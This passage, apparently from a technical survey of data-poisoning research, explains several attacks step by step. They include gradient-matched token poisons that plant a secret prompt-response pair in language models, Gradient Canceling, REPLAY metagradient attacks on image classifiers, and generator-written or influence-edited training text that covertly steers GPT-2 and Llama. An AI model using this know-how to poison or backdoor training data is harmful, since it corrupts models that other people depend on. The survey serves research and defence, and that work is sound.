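Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't adjust them slightly as they would a pixel. Bouaziz and colleagues replaced each token of a poison with a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, and fed the model the average of the tokens' vectors, weighted by these probabilities. The matching objective is differentiable in the probabilities, so the researchers could optimize them. They then sampled actual tokens from the distributions and scattered the resulting text through the training data, repeating it until it made up the share they wanted.

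They trained victims with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, using 5 billion tokens for each of the two smaller models and 10 billion for the largest. In the main comparison, on the 360-million-parameter model, poisons made up 0.003% of the training tokens, about 150,000. The poisons still had some effect at 0.001%.

To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's $k$ most likely next tokens. The response was drawn at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so a model that never trained on the poisons matches each token with probability $k/V$. The number of matches for such a model follows a binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability that it would match at least as many tokens as the suspect did. With $k = 20$ and $V = 49{,}136$, the probability is about 1 in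 2,500 for each token and about 3 in $10^{14}$ for four matches out of four.

This is close to the best result on the 360-million-parameter model, where Bouaziz and colleagues used four secrets with one-token responses and reached $10^{-14}$. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with four five-token responses, the probability was about $10^{-55}$. These figures are convincing because the randomness comes from the owner's draw and requires no assumption about the model. However, they measure how confidently the owner can detect the poison, and the $10^{-14}$ result is based on only four tokens.

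The secret never appears in full in the training data, but the sample poison that Bouaziz and colleagues print repeats fragments of it, including its last two words, among mostly disconnected words. To test whether such overlaps explain the effect, they made other poisons by inserting pairs of tokens, one from the prompt and one from the response, into random text. These reached only $10^{-4}$ on the 360-million-parameter model, so matching gradients does more than pair tokens.

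The poisons had no clear effect on model quality. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 64.4% without poisons and 63.5% to 64.4% with them. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, it scored 36.5% without poisons and 36.1% to 36.4% with them. The models were small and briefly trained, and all of them scored near the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, so that test could hardly have shown any damage.

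Poisons transferred between model sizes, and larger surrogates made better ones. Against the 135-million-parameter model, poisons crafted on a model of the same size gave a probability of about $10^{-3}$, and those crafted on the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. All the models shared a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Bouaziz and colleagues did not test the poisons on a model with a different tokenizer. The poisons do not resemble ordinary writing, and an off-the-shelf text-quality classifier rated every one as low quality.

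## Metagradient descent, 2025: differentiating through the whole run

MetaPoison and Witches' Brew could change a network's answer on one chosen image, but MetaPoison did little damage when the goal was to lower accuracy on all test data. Lowering overall accuracy is harder because the clean images, still nearly all of the training set, counteract the poison. Statisticians have studied similar problems since the 1960s using the Huber contamination model, in which an adversary corrupts a small fraction of a sample.

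In 2025, Engstrom and colleagues lowered a small image classifier's accuracy by about 14 percentage points by altering 2.5% of its training set. They chose the alterations by differentiating through the victim's entire training run, a calculation that the strongest earlier attacks on deep networks had avoided. They note that it had been difficult even to lower a network's accuracy by more percentage points than the percentage of training data poisoned.

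### Total Gradient Descent Ascent

Crude poisoning barely affects neural networks. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, added as many mislabeled digits to MNIST as it had clean ones. A small fully connected network lost 0.1 points of accuracy, and a convolutional network 0.07.

Total Gradient Descent Ascent treats poisoning as a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker moves first by choosing the poisons and the victim responds by training on them. To predict the victim's response, the attacker uses the implicit formula from the attacks of 2012–2017, solving the linear system by conjugate gradients instead of inverting the Hessian. The attack alternates between one update by the attacker and 20 training steps for a copy of the victim.

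The formula assumes that training has converged, but the copy of the victim is still adjusting to the latest poisons. The copy also trains on a series of slightly different poison sets, while the real victim trains from scratch on the final set.

Lu and colleagues trained a second network that takes a clean image and its label and produces a poisoned image with the same label. They first taught this generator to reproduce its input, so that the poisons would start out looking like real images. Because the attacker updates the generator's weights rather than each poison's pixels, crafting takes the same time however many poisons the attacker wants. Older indiscriminate attacks made poisons one at a time.

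On all of MNIST with a 3% budget, the back-gradient attack of 2017 ran for 2,153 hours against a convolutional network and lowered its accuracy by 0.09 points. Total Gradient Descent Ascent took 75 hours and lowered it by 1.11 points. The same attack lowered accuracy by 1.50 points on a fully connected network and 2.79 points on logistic regression. Lu and colleagues also found that older attacks on a task with two digits did less damage as the training set grew, even with the budget fixed at 3%. Results on 1,000 images, like those from 2017, can therefore overstate an attack's strength.

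CIFAR-10 was easier to poison. Poisons crafted over 162 hours on eight GPUs lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.54 points, from 94.95% to 89.41%. MetaPoison, adapted to the same goal, lowered it by 2.05 points, less than the 3% poisoning budget.

### Gradient Canceling

These losses were small, perhaps because the attackers had not optimized their poisons well enough, or perhaps because a small number of poisons cannot produce a bad network. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, compared poisoning with parameter corruption, in which the attacker edits the trained weights directly. Their earlier poisons had moved the weights of the MNIST convolutional network by 74% of their original size and reduced accuracy by 1.11 points. Editing the weights by 50%, in a direction chosen to do harm, reduced it by almost 25 points, so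 the poisons had moved the weights far enough, but not in a harmful direction.

Gradient Canceling therefore chooses the bad weights first. The attacker corrupts a cleanly trained model until it performs badly, then looks for poisons that would make training come to rest at those weights. Write $\bar g_c$ for the average training gradient of the clean data at the bad weights, $\bar g_p$ for the average gradient of the poisons there, and $\varepsilon$ for the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. Training can rest at the bad weights only if the total gradient is zero, so the attacker adjusts the poisons' pixels to minimize

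$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\,\bar g_c + \varepsilon\,\bar g_p\,\big\|^2 .$$

The bad weights stay fixed, so there is no training run to differentiate. Witches' Brew also works at fixed weights, but it uses the weights of a normally trained model and matches only the direction of a gradient. In this attack, the poisons' gradient must cancel the clean data's in length as well as direction, so with a budget of 3%, the poisons' average gradient must be about 33 times as long as the clean data's.

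Some weights are out of reach at a given budget. Logistic regression shows why. Suppose the bad weights are $w$ and a poison has the score $t$ on the side of its own label, so that a large $t$ means the model classifies it confidently and correctly. The poison's gradient, measured along $w$, is

$$-\frac{t}{1+e^{t}} .$$

A poison with a small $t$ hardly pulls along $w$, and one with a large $t$ already fits so well that it has almost no gradient left. The strongest possible pull is about 0.28, at a $t$ of about 1.28. If the clean data push the weights back toward zero with strength $\langle w, \bar g_c\rangle$, the poisons can balance them only if

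$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \tau = \frac{\langle w, \bar g_c\rangle}{0.28} .$$

Lu and colleagues confirmed this on a toy dataset of 200 points, where the attack took accuracy from 100% to 0% when the budget reached $\tau$ but not below it. Least-squares regression has no such threshold, because a single point far enough away can pull the weights as hard as the attacker likes. For neural networks, reaching the threshold is necessary for the attack to succeed but does not guarantee it.

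The threshold limits which weights an attacker can produce, not how much damage they can do. For a linear classifier, halving the bad weights leaves every prediction the same but makes the weights easier to reach. On MNIST this lowered the threshold for logistic regression from 1.15 to 0.54, and the damage at a 3% budget rose from 23 points to 44. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.29, so reaching the bad weights would take more poisons than clean images. With only 3%, the victim could not reach them but still lost 13.7 points, while the bad weights themselves scored 21.7 points below the clean model.

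The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-18 lost on CIFAR-10, starting from 94.95%. Budgets are relative to the size of the clean dataset, so at a 100% budget, half of the final training set is poisoned.

| Attack | 3% | 10% | 100% |
|--|--|--|--|
| Gradient Canceling | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| Total Gradient Descent Ascent | 5.5 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| Gradient matching | 6.0 | 7.6 | 9.8 |

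Training may not reach the bad weights even if the gradient there is zero. A network's loss has many points with zero gradient, and a victim model that starts from random weights may end up at a different one. In their *ICML 2023 rebuttal* to reviewers, Lu and colleagues accepted that their condition is insufficient for such models and defended it as one they could compute. They did retrain every victim from scratch to measure the damage, using the same random seed for all the attacks they compared.

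### REPLAY

Engstrom and colleagues optimized the poisoned data directly to damage the trained model, without first choosing bad weights to aim for. This required the metagradient of a complete training run, which was hard to compute because of the storage needed. A method called step-wise differentiation saves every training state, then goes back through them one update at a time.

The Adam optimizer keeps two running averages for every weight. For a model with a billion weights, the weights and averages take up 12 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so storing them at each of 1,000 steps takes 12 terabytes.

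Engstrom and colleagues save only a few states and recompute the others by training forward from them. This works only if training is deterministic, so they fix the data order, augmentation and all other randomness. Recomputing then reproduces the later states without the errors of the back-gradient attack, which ran the training steps in reverse.

The REPLAY algorithm divides the run into $k$ segments, and each segment into $k$ smaller ones, until the pieces are short enough to hold in memory. For example, with $k = 4$, it divides a run of 1,024 states into segments of 256 states, then 64, and so on.

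1. Train the model, saving states 0, 256, 512 and 768.
2. Replay the last quarter from state 768, saving every 64th state.
3. Replay from state 960, saving every 16th state, and then from state 1,008, saving every fourth.
4. Replay from state 1,020 and keep the last four states, 1,020 to 1,023.
5. Differentiate backward through these four, delete them, and recompute the four before them from state 1,016.

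The calculation continues this way back to the start of the run, deleting each group of saved states when it has finished with that stretch of training. There are five levels of division, because $4^5 = 1{,}024$, and each level has at most four saved states, so the attacker stores about 20 states at a time instead of 1,024. Each level replays the run at most once, so the total is about six runs' worth of training steps, including the original run.

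REPLAY stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states for a run of $T$ steps and takes about $1+\log_k T$ runs' worth of training steps. For a run of 1,024 steps, it would need about 20 states and 11 runs' worth of steps with $k = 2$, or 64 states and three runs' worth with $k = 32$.

Engstrom and colleagues report using metagradients on models with up to 2 billion weights. They fine-tuned the largest, the language model Gemma-2B, by training only small matrices added to its fixed weights, so the training state was much smaller than the model.

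### Correct gradients that do not help

Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY to compute exact metagradients for standard training procedures, but these often had infinite entries and were generally no help in optimization.

The long product of factors in the unrolled formula can overflow, and the optimizer can also produce infinite entries. Adam divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average $v$ of squared gradients. The derivative of $\sqrt v$ is $1/(2\sqrt v)$, which grows without bound as $v$ approaches zero, so a weight that has received almost no gradient can contribute a very large term. In their experiments with Adam, Engstrom and colleagues added a small constant inside the square root to prevent this.

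A finite metagradient can also mislead. Take the function

$$f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x).$$

A function can rise at a rate of 1 over any sizeable distance, with ripples too small to matter, and still have a very different slope at a single point. In one such function, the slope ranges from −9 to 11 and is negative at nearly half of all points. Someone who follows the slope will often go the wrong way, even if they computed it exactly. Engstrom and colleagues found a similar landscape in standard training. When they plotted the loss on single test images against changes to 1,000 training images, the surface was jagged.

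Optimization theory describes this with a number $\beta$ that limits how fast the gradient changes. A gradient step of size $1/\beta$ is guaranteed to lower the function by at least $\|\nabla f\|^2/2\beta$. When $\beta$ is large, the attacker can count on progress only from tiny steps, and each step requires at least one training run.

### Measuring metasmoothness

Engstrom and colleagues looked for training procedures that respond more smoothly to changes in the data. Measuring $\beta$ directly would mean searching over all possible changes to the data, so they used a test that takes only three training runs. The first run uses the original data, the second shifts the data by a small amount $h$ in a random direction $v$, and the third shifts it by $2h$ in the same direction. The runs are otherwise identical.

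Call the three sets of final weights $\theta^{(0)}$, $\theta^{(1)}$ and $\theta^{(2)}$. If training responds smoothly, a weight that rose with the first shift should rise again with the second. The score is

$$\hat S = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\;\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\theta^{(1)}_i-\theta^{(0)}_i\big)\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\theta^{(2)}_i-\theta^{(1)}_i\big), \qquad d_i = \big|\theta^{(2)}_i-\theta^{(0)}_i\big| .$$

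Each weight counts +1 if it moved in the same direction both times and −1 if it reversed direction, and weights with larger net movements count for more. For example, if a model's three weights move by +0.3 then +0.2, +0.2 then −0.1, and −0.1 then −0.3, the sizes of their net movements are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so the score is 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8.

A score of 1 means that every weight kept moving in the same direction. If training were so erratic that the three runs gave unrelated weights, agreements and disagreements would cancel on average and the score would be near 0. The test does not use metagradients, so numerical errors in REPLAY cannot affect it. It also uses the weights rather than a particular loss, so its result applies to whatever goal the attacker chooses later.

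The test covers only one random direction, starting from the unaltered data, but an attack may move the data far from there in nonrandom directions. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge the approximation and checked whether the score was still useful. They trained a ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 using many different training procedures, and used metagradients to raise its validation loss. They could raise the loss more when the training procedure had a higher score.

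To find a smooth procedure, they tried a fixed list of changes and compared the scores. Several changes helped:

- placing batch normalization before each activation function instead of after it
- making the network wider
- scaling down the network's final outputs

The victim in the attack also used average pooling instead of max pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each patch of an image, so a small change in a pixel can switch which value gets through, which can't happen with average pooling.

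These changes affected accuracy only slightly. The most accurate procedures were not always smooth, but the smoothest came close to the best accuracy. Batch size also affected the score.

### The attack on CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the training images, or 2.5%, but could not choose which ones. The attacker could change the labels of these images and set their pixels to any values in the valid image range. This gave the attacker about 3 million pixel values and 10,000 label values to adjust.

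The attack starts from the original 1,000 images and repeats four steps.

1. Train a new victim from random initial weights on a newly shuffled training set that contains the current poisons.
2. Measure its loss on a random batch of validation images.
3. Use REPLAY to compute the metagradient of that loss with respect to the poisons.
4. Change every value by the same small amount in the direction given by the sign of its metagradient, then move any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted one.

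Using a new initialization and shuffle in each round keeps the poisons from fitting a single run. Over many rounds, changes that help in only one run tend to cancel, while changes that help in most runs add up. MetaPoison averaged over many surrogates for the same reason, but it differentiated through only two training steps, whereas a 12-epoch run on 40,000 images in batches of 250 takes 1,920.

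Poisoning 1,000 training images cut accuracy on the 10,000 test images from 92.4% to 78%, which is about 1,400 more errors and nearly triple the error rate. A single-layer network trained on clean CIFAR-10 reaches 83%. Engstrom and colleagues measured the attack's effect on models trained with new initial weights and a new shuffle, so the poisons were not fitted to those particular runs.

The poisons also worked on test images that played no part in crafting them. They might not have, because metagradients can overfit the examples that define the goal. Engstrom and colleagues saw this when they used the method to improve a model instead, by choosing which of 270,679 examples to fine-tune Gemma-2B on. They optimized the model's loss on only 23 examples from a reasoning benchmark and 57 from a knowledge benchmark. The chosen data improved accuracy on the two benchmarks by 1.5 and 1.3 points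 over training on everything, but the gap between the loss on those examples and the loss on held-out ones grew during optimization. The poisoning attack had many more examples to optimize on, with 10,000 validation images.

### Why Gradient Canceling did so much worse

When Engstrom and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling on the same task, it lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. Lu and colleagues had reported a 13.7-point drop on the same dataset at a similar budget. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that the poisons be valid images.

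An image file stores each color value between 0 and a fixed maximum, but an optimizer that doesn't enforce this limit can make a pixel several times brighter than white. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is its pixel values multiplied by a single number, so larger values can produce a larger gradient. Gradient Canceling requires large gradients because a few poisons have to cancel the gradient of the whole clean dataset. In a toy regression, Lu and colleagues found that the attack placed its poisons farther from the clean data when the budget was smaller.

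On MNIST, clipping the poisons to the range of the clean data roughly halved the damage at a 3% budget. Logistic regression lost 11 points instead of 23, the fully connected network 3.3 instead of 6.1, and the convolutional network 5.9 instead of 9.6. According to the *ICML 2023 rebuttal*, the clipped attack still did more damage than the methods it had been compared with.

Halving the damage would still leave about 7 points on CIFAR-10, so clipping on that scale does not explain a result below 1 point. The limit may weaken the attack more on color photographs than on digits, but the victims also differed. Lu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to convergence, while Engstrom and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 for a few epochs. Whether poisons replace clean images or are added alongside them probably matters little, since Lu and colleagues tried both on MNIST and got nearly the same damage.

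Labels may also contribute to the gap between the two attacks, since Lu and colleagues adjusted only the pixels in Gradient Canceling, while the metagradient attack could adjust the labels too. The tenfold advantage that Engstrom and colleagues report therefore depends on their test conditions. But with valid images and a slightly smaller budget, their attack did about as much damage as Gradient Canceling did in its original experiments.

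### Victims with ordinary training

The attacker cannot make the victim use a smooth training procedure. Engstrom and colleagues therefore trained a standard, non-metasmooth version of the same classifier on data containing the finished poisons. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, and this drop was about 70% as large as the one in the smooth version.

Metagradients of the standard training procedure would have been of little use. The attacker needs a smooth procedure only while crafting the poisons, as a surrogate for the victim's real one. Training that responds erratically to small changes in the data does not protect the victim, because the poisons do not depend on small changes.

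The two victims in the test had the same recipe and dataset except for the details that affect metasmoothness, so the result does not show whether the poisons would work on a very different architecture.

### Limits of the result

The attack is not clean-label. It keeps pixel values in the valid range but does not limit how much an image can change, so a person could notice the changes in the poisons. Tighter limits made Witches' Brew much less successful, so the 14-point loss does not show what an attacker could do with changes too small to see.

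The attacker also has unusual control over labels. The attack treats a label as a probability distribution over the ten classes, so an image could be labeled 60% cat and 40% truck. Most image datasets give each picture a single class, and someone who plants pictures on the web for others to label would not control the label at all. The earlier attacks by Lu and colleagues were more restricted because they left the labels unchanged.

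The attacker also has the other 39,000 training images and the complete training recipe, and lacks only the random initialization and the order of the data. The transfer result slightly relaxes the assumption that the attacker knows the recipe. The assumption about the data is harder to satisfy, because someone who contributes 2.5% of a dataset will rarely know the rest.

The victim was small and trained briefly. Engstrom and colleagues' main text describes a 12-epoch run with outputs scaled down by a factor of 10, but their list of settings gives 18 epochs and a factor of 8, so the exact recipe is uncertain. Either run is short compared with those in other poisoning studies. Gradient matching became less effective when the victim trained for longer. The same could happen here, though an attacker who expected longer training could differentiate through a longer run.

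Computation limits how far the method can scale. In every round, the attacker trains a model and then differentiates through each training step. Because a training step already includes a backward pass, this means running a backward pass over a backward pass, which Engstrom and colleagues say takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary one. Replaying the run from saved states adds more computation. The rounds also can't run in parallel, because each depends on the poisons from the one before.

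With a small model, the attacker can avoid replaying training by saving every state. A network with 10 million weights and momentum has a training state of about 80 megabytes, so all 1,920 states of a short run would fit on a 200-gigabyte disk. This is impractical for large models, which also can't use some of the techniques that make ordinary training fast. Engstrom and colleagues' code requires 32-bit arithmetic, while developers often train large models at lower precision. It also can't use FlashAttention, a program that speeds up the attention layers in language models, because nobody had written a version that supports a backward pass over a backward pass.

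## Poisoned text for language models, 2026: exact metagradients and influence functions

Engstrom and colleagues improved their poisoned images by changing every pixel slightly in the direction of the metagradient. An attacker can't change text this way because tokens are discrete. A language model looks up a list of numbers, the embedding, for each token, and the attacker can compute a metagradient with respect to an embedding. But GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has only 50,257 embeddings, one per token, so a small step along the gradient leads to a point that matches no token. Rounding to the nearest token will usually restore the original one. Substituting a different token is a large change, which a metagradient predicts poorly.

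Testing every replacement isn't practical either. A passage of 128 tokens allows about 6.4 million single-token replacements, and a useful poison may need several at once. *Winter Soldier* avoided such a search, but its poisons didn't resemble ordinary writing. In 2026, one group had a language model write the poisons and used metagradients only to grade them, while another used influence functions to edit existing documents.

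### The dataset policy gradient

Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, differentiate with respect to the weight on each example's training loss, which is continuous even when the example is text. The first section used the same derivative for attribution. This derivative estimates how much each example helps the attacker but doesn't indicate how to rewrite it. A second language model, the generator, does the rewriting. It produces many outputs, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Thrush and colleagues call the method the dataset policy gradient.

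Let $\phi$ be the attacker's loss, as before. Each round has five parts.

1. Give the generator a batch of Wikipedia articles and have it write four rephrasings of each.
2. Train a surrogate on all the rephrasings, multiplying the loss on example $i$ by a weight $w_i$. Every weight is 1, so this is ordinary training.
3. Measure $\phi$ on the trained surrogate and differentiate back through its training to the weights, using Engstrom and colleagues' method.
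4. Give each rephrasing the reward $r_i = -\partial\phi/\partial w_i$, which is positive if training on it more heavily would lower the attacker's loss.
5. Compare each reward with those of the other rephrasings of the same article, and update the generator to make the better ones more likely.

The surrogate then returns to its starting weights for the next round. The generator is prompted to rephrase the article and keep its meaning, so only the rewards train it toward the attacker's goal.

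An attacker could instead train a model on each batch of text and use the final value of $\phi$ as one reward for the whole batch. The metagradient gives a separate value for each rephrasing in the batch, which meant 98,304 values per training run in the largest experiment. Thrush and colleagues estimate that the single-reward approach could take thousands of times as much computation as ordinary reinforcement learning for a language model.

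### What the theorem covers

Write $\psi$ for the generator's weights, $\pi_\psi(x)$ for the probability that it writes the text $x$, and $\theta_T(D)$ for the weights the surrogate reaches after training on a dataset $D$. The attacker wants to minimize

$$F(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi_\psi}\big[\phi(\theta_T(D))\big].$$

A small change in $\psi$ makes the generator write some texts more often and others less often. Thrush and colleagues approximate this by keeping the texts that the current generator, with weights $\psi_0$, has already written, and multiplying the training loss on each by

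$$w_i = \frac{\pi_\psi(x_i)}{\pi_{\psi_0}(x_i)} .$$

If the changed generator would write a text 1% more often, its weight becomes 1.01. Call the average of $\phi$ under this reweighting $F'$. By the chain rule, its gradient at $\psi_0$ is

$$\nabla F'(\psi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi_{\psi_0}}\Big[\sum_i \frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i}\,\nabla_\psi\log\pi_\psi(x_i)\Big].$$

This has the form of a standard policy gradient, the update used in reinforcement learning, with the metagradient in place of the reward. The update therefore follows the gradient of $F'$ on average. The attacker wants the gradient of $F$, which would take too much computation, and the theorem limits how far the gradient of $F'$ can be from it.

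The two differ because reweighting a text adds a different amount of noise to training than writing it more often. Suppose a text has probability $p$ and a training gradient of size $g$. Doubling its frequency or doubling its weight brings its average contribution to $2pg$ either way. But the average square of the contribution is $2pg^2$ if the text appears twice as often and $4pg^2$ if it counts double. Large batches average out more of this noise, and a small learning rate weakens its effect. For $T$ steps of stochastic gradient descent with batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$, Thrush and colleagues prove that the gap between the two gradients is at most of the order of

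$$\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T}.$$

In the statement of their theorem, $T$ is the number of steps, but in the proof it is the number of steps times the learning rate. Under either definition, the bound gets looser as training gets longer.

The proof requires the surrogate to train by plain stochastic gradient descent on a convex, smooth loss whose slope stays bounded, with some gradient noise in every direction. The attacker's loss must be bounded and can't change too quickly with the weights. The generator's log-probabilities need bounded first and second derivatives. Thrush and colleagues also assume that $F'$ has bounded second derivatives, a form of metasmoothness.

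The paper describes these conditions as fairly standard, but a language model's loss is not convex, and in the experiments the method worked much better with the Adam optimizer than with the plain gradient descent used in the proof. The paper conjectures that a similar bound holds for Adam. The theorem explains why the method is reasonable, but only the experiments test it on language models.

### A QR code in the output layer

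In every experiment, the generator started as the version of Llama 3.2 Instruct with about one billion weights. For the first experiment, Thrush and colleagues used GPT-2 as the surrogate and tested how finely they could control a model through its training text. GPT-2's last layer is a large matrix that turns internal features into a score for every token. They wanted training to raise or lower each weight in the matrix's upper-left 21-by-21 corner so that the increases and decreases formed a QR code.

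Let $Y$ be the desired pattern, with entries of 1 and −1, and $\Delta$ the change in the corner's weights during training. The loss is the average over the 441 entries of

$$\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-20\,Y\Delta}\big),$$

which falls as a weight moves in the desired direction. In each of 200 rounds, the generator wrote 98,304 rephrasings of up to 128 tokens, and the surrogate trained on them for 96 steps. After the last round, GPT-2 trained for 96 steps on the generator's text in the ordinary way, and the signs of the changes formed a scannable QR code.

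Thrush and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of its computational cost, and they did not test it separately on unseen articles. QR codes have error correction, so a code can scan even if a few signs are wrong. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, here 0.000005, so 96 steps can shift it by only about 0.0005. Anyone who wants to read the code needs the original weights to subtract from the trained ones.

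They compared variants of the method on a smaller version of the task, a 6-by-7 image of the number 67. They unrolled 96, 8 or 1 steps of surrogate training, adjusting the number of rounds to keep the total amount of text the same, and always tested the result by training GPT-2 for 96 steps on rephrasings of new articles. More unrolled steps generally gave more stable results, although the link with final performance was weak. Only Adam with 96 unrolled steps got all 42 signs right. Its first run came close, and it succeeded on a second run with a different sample of articles.

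The poisons look mostly like ordinary paraphrases. In Thrush and colleagues' printed samples, the last rephrasing of an article about a rally co-driver is coherent, though it opens with a chatty offer of help. An earlier one calls him a firefighter, and another has a fragment of program code mid-sentence. Some of these errors may come from the sampling setting, which allowed unlikely words. A reader would probably blame a weak language model and would have no reason to suspect an image in the weights.

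The text doesn't always stay readable. In another experiment, the goal was to reduce the norm of GPT-2's output matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Only the variants that used Adam made reasonable progress, and the one that unrolled a single step leveled off early. All the reductions were small because the test was limited to 96 training steps. In the printed samples, from a variant that unrolled eight steps, the rephrasings had become strings of mostly unrelated words by round 48 of 120. The reward doesn't penalize nonsense because it depends only on a rephrasing's effect on the weights.

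### Other languages and a random identifier

Thrush and colleagues then chose goals for which they could guess what the best training text would look like. They used the billion-weight Llama model as both generator and surrogate, unrolled a single training step, and defined the attacker's loss as the surrogate's loss on story passages in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The articles were in English and the prompt did not mention translation. In all four cases the generator learned to write in the target language, as judged by the language model GPT-4.1 nano. In the Spanish samples it began writing stories before it switched to Spanish.

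Thrush and colleagues tried simpler rewards for text that resembled the passages, either in its embedding or letter by letter, and for text that a language classifier recognized as the right language. These rewards rarely led to the right language, and when they did, the generator soon repeated a few words. With the Spanish classifier, for example, it ended up writing "el año en el año" over and over.

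To see whether the effect lasted beyond one step, they trained new copies of Llama for about 150 steps on 10 million tokens from each finished generator, mixed with some ordinary web text. The table shows perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, on passages they had not used for crafting.

| Training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
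| Rephrasings from the original generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Generator trained with metagradients through plain gradient descent | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| Generator trained with metagradients through Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| Real passages in the target language | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

The poisoned text also worked on the base version of Llama, which was not used to craft it, lowering the model's perplexity on the Spanish passages from 163 to 20. The two versions are closely related, so this is a modest test of transfer.

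In the last experiment, the attacker's loss was the surrogate's loss on a random 32-character identifier. After three times as many rounds as in the language experiments, the generator had learned to write the identifier, which was not in its prompt or its first outputs. It had also stopped rephrasing the articles, and its later samples open with the identifier and continue with unrelated mathematics.

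These results show that the rewards carry detailed information, but they are poor examples of hidden poison. The best way to teach a model Spanish is to show it Spanish, and the generator learned to do that. The poison is likely to be hidden only when no text demonstrates the goal openly, as with the pattern in the weights.

### Why the optimizer matters

Thrush and colleagues report that differentiating through plain gradient descent instead of Adam made the method fail. With one unrolled step of gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$, the reward is

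$$r_i = \eta\,\big\langle\nabla\phi,\;\nabla\ell_i\big\rangle,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the training loss on example $i$ and $\nabla\phi$ is the gradient after the step. This is the same comparison of gradients that Witches' Brew uses, without the correction for length. Thrush and colleagues regard it as an approximation to an influence function.

Adam's rescaling of each weight's step changes the reward. Write $g_k$ for the component of the batch gradient that belongs to weight $k$ and $c$ for the small constant inside Adam's square root, which Thrush and colleagues set to $10^{-9}$. If Adam's running averages start at zero, its first step changes the weight by about $\eta\, g_k/\sqrt{g_k^2 + c}$. Differentiating this gives

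$$r_i \approx \eta\sum_k \frac{c}{(g_k^2+c)^{3/2}}\;\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial\theta_k}\;\frac{\partial\ell_i}{\partial\theta_k}.$$

The extra factor is largest where $g_k$ is near zero and about 1,000 times smaller where $g_k$ is ten times $\sqrt{c}$. An example therefore has little effect on a weight that already gets a large gradient from the rest of the batch, because Adam would move that weight by almost the same amount anyway. It has much more effect on a weight that gets a gradient near zero from the rest of the batch. Comparing gradients ignores this difference.

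Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for plain gradient descent and did not tune Adam, which gave gradient descent one advantage in the comparison. But in the experiments on GPT-2's weights, they also tested the gradient-descent poisons on victims that trained with gradient descent, so the failures there could come from the final training as well as from the metagradients.

Thrush and colleagues write that the method failed even when the victim trained with Adam, but the table above doesn't fully support this. Text from the gradient-descent generators was not in the right language, yet it lowered perplexity in all four languages, in Spanish from 204 to 54. Adam's metagradients were clearly better, but those from gradient descent still carried useful information about the goal.

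### Editing existing documents with influence functions

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the older poisoning attacks. The attacker has a surrogate model and a sample of similar training data, and may alter 100 to 200 existing documents, or 0.02% to 0.2% of the training set. The attacker does not control the order of the data or any later training. The altered documents are meant to change the model's behavior without openly demonstrating the new behavior.

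Infusion uses the influence formula that Koh and Liang applied to photographs of dogs and fish, but estimates the curvature with less computation. Rosser and colleagues replace the Hessian with an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with two small matrices. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full block of the Hessian has about 69 billion entries, while the two small matrices have about 524,000 in total.

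The attack scores all the training documents by influence and picks the 100 that most hinder the attacker's goal. It changes these in many small steps in the direction the formula gives, then puts them back in the training set. To measure the effect, Rosser and colleagues load a copy of the model saved late in training and repeat only the last part of training on the altered data.

### Images

On CIFAR-10, they trained a small ResNet for ten epochs on 45,000 images, altered 100 of them (0.22%) and repeated the tenth epoch. They ran 2,000 experiments, pairing each of 200 test images with all ten possible target classes. The probability of the target class rose every time, by 23 percentage points on average. The model predicted the target class in 37% of experiments, up from 10% before the change.

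The starting figure is 10% because each image appears with all ten target classes, one of which is always the model's original answer. In the 1,800 experiments where the target differed from the original answer, 547 answers (30%) changed to the target class.

The 100 altered images worked much better than random noise of the same maximum size, which had almost no effect. They also worked better than replacing the most influential training image with a copy of the test image carrying the wrong label. Replacing all 100 with such copies generally worked better than Infusion, but a person reviewing the data could spot the copies far more easily. Altering 100 random images, instead of choosing them by influence, gave markedly weaker results.

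The test favors the attacker because the victim resumes training from the weights the attacker used to compute the poisons. When Rosser and colleagues repeated more of the training, the effect generally shrank, and it was weaker when the victim trained for all ten epochs from the start. They suggest that longer training gives the model more time to recover and makes the linear approximation less accurate. By contrast, the main results in MetaPoison and Witches' Brew came from victims trained from scratch.

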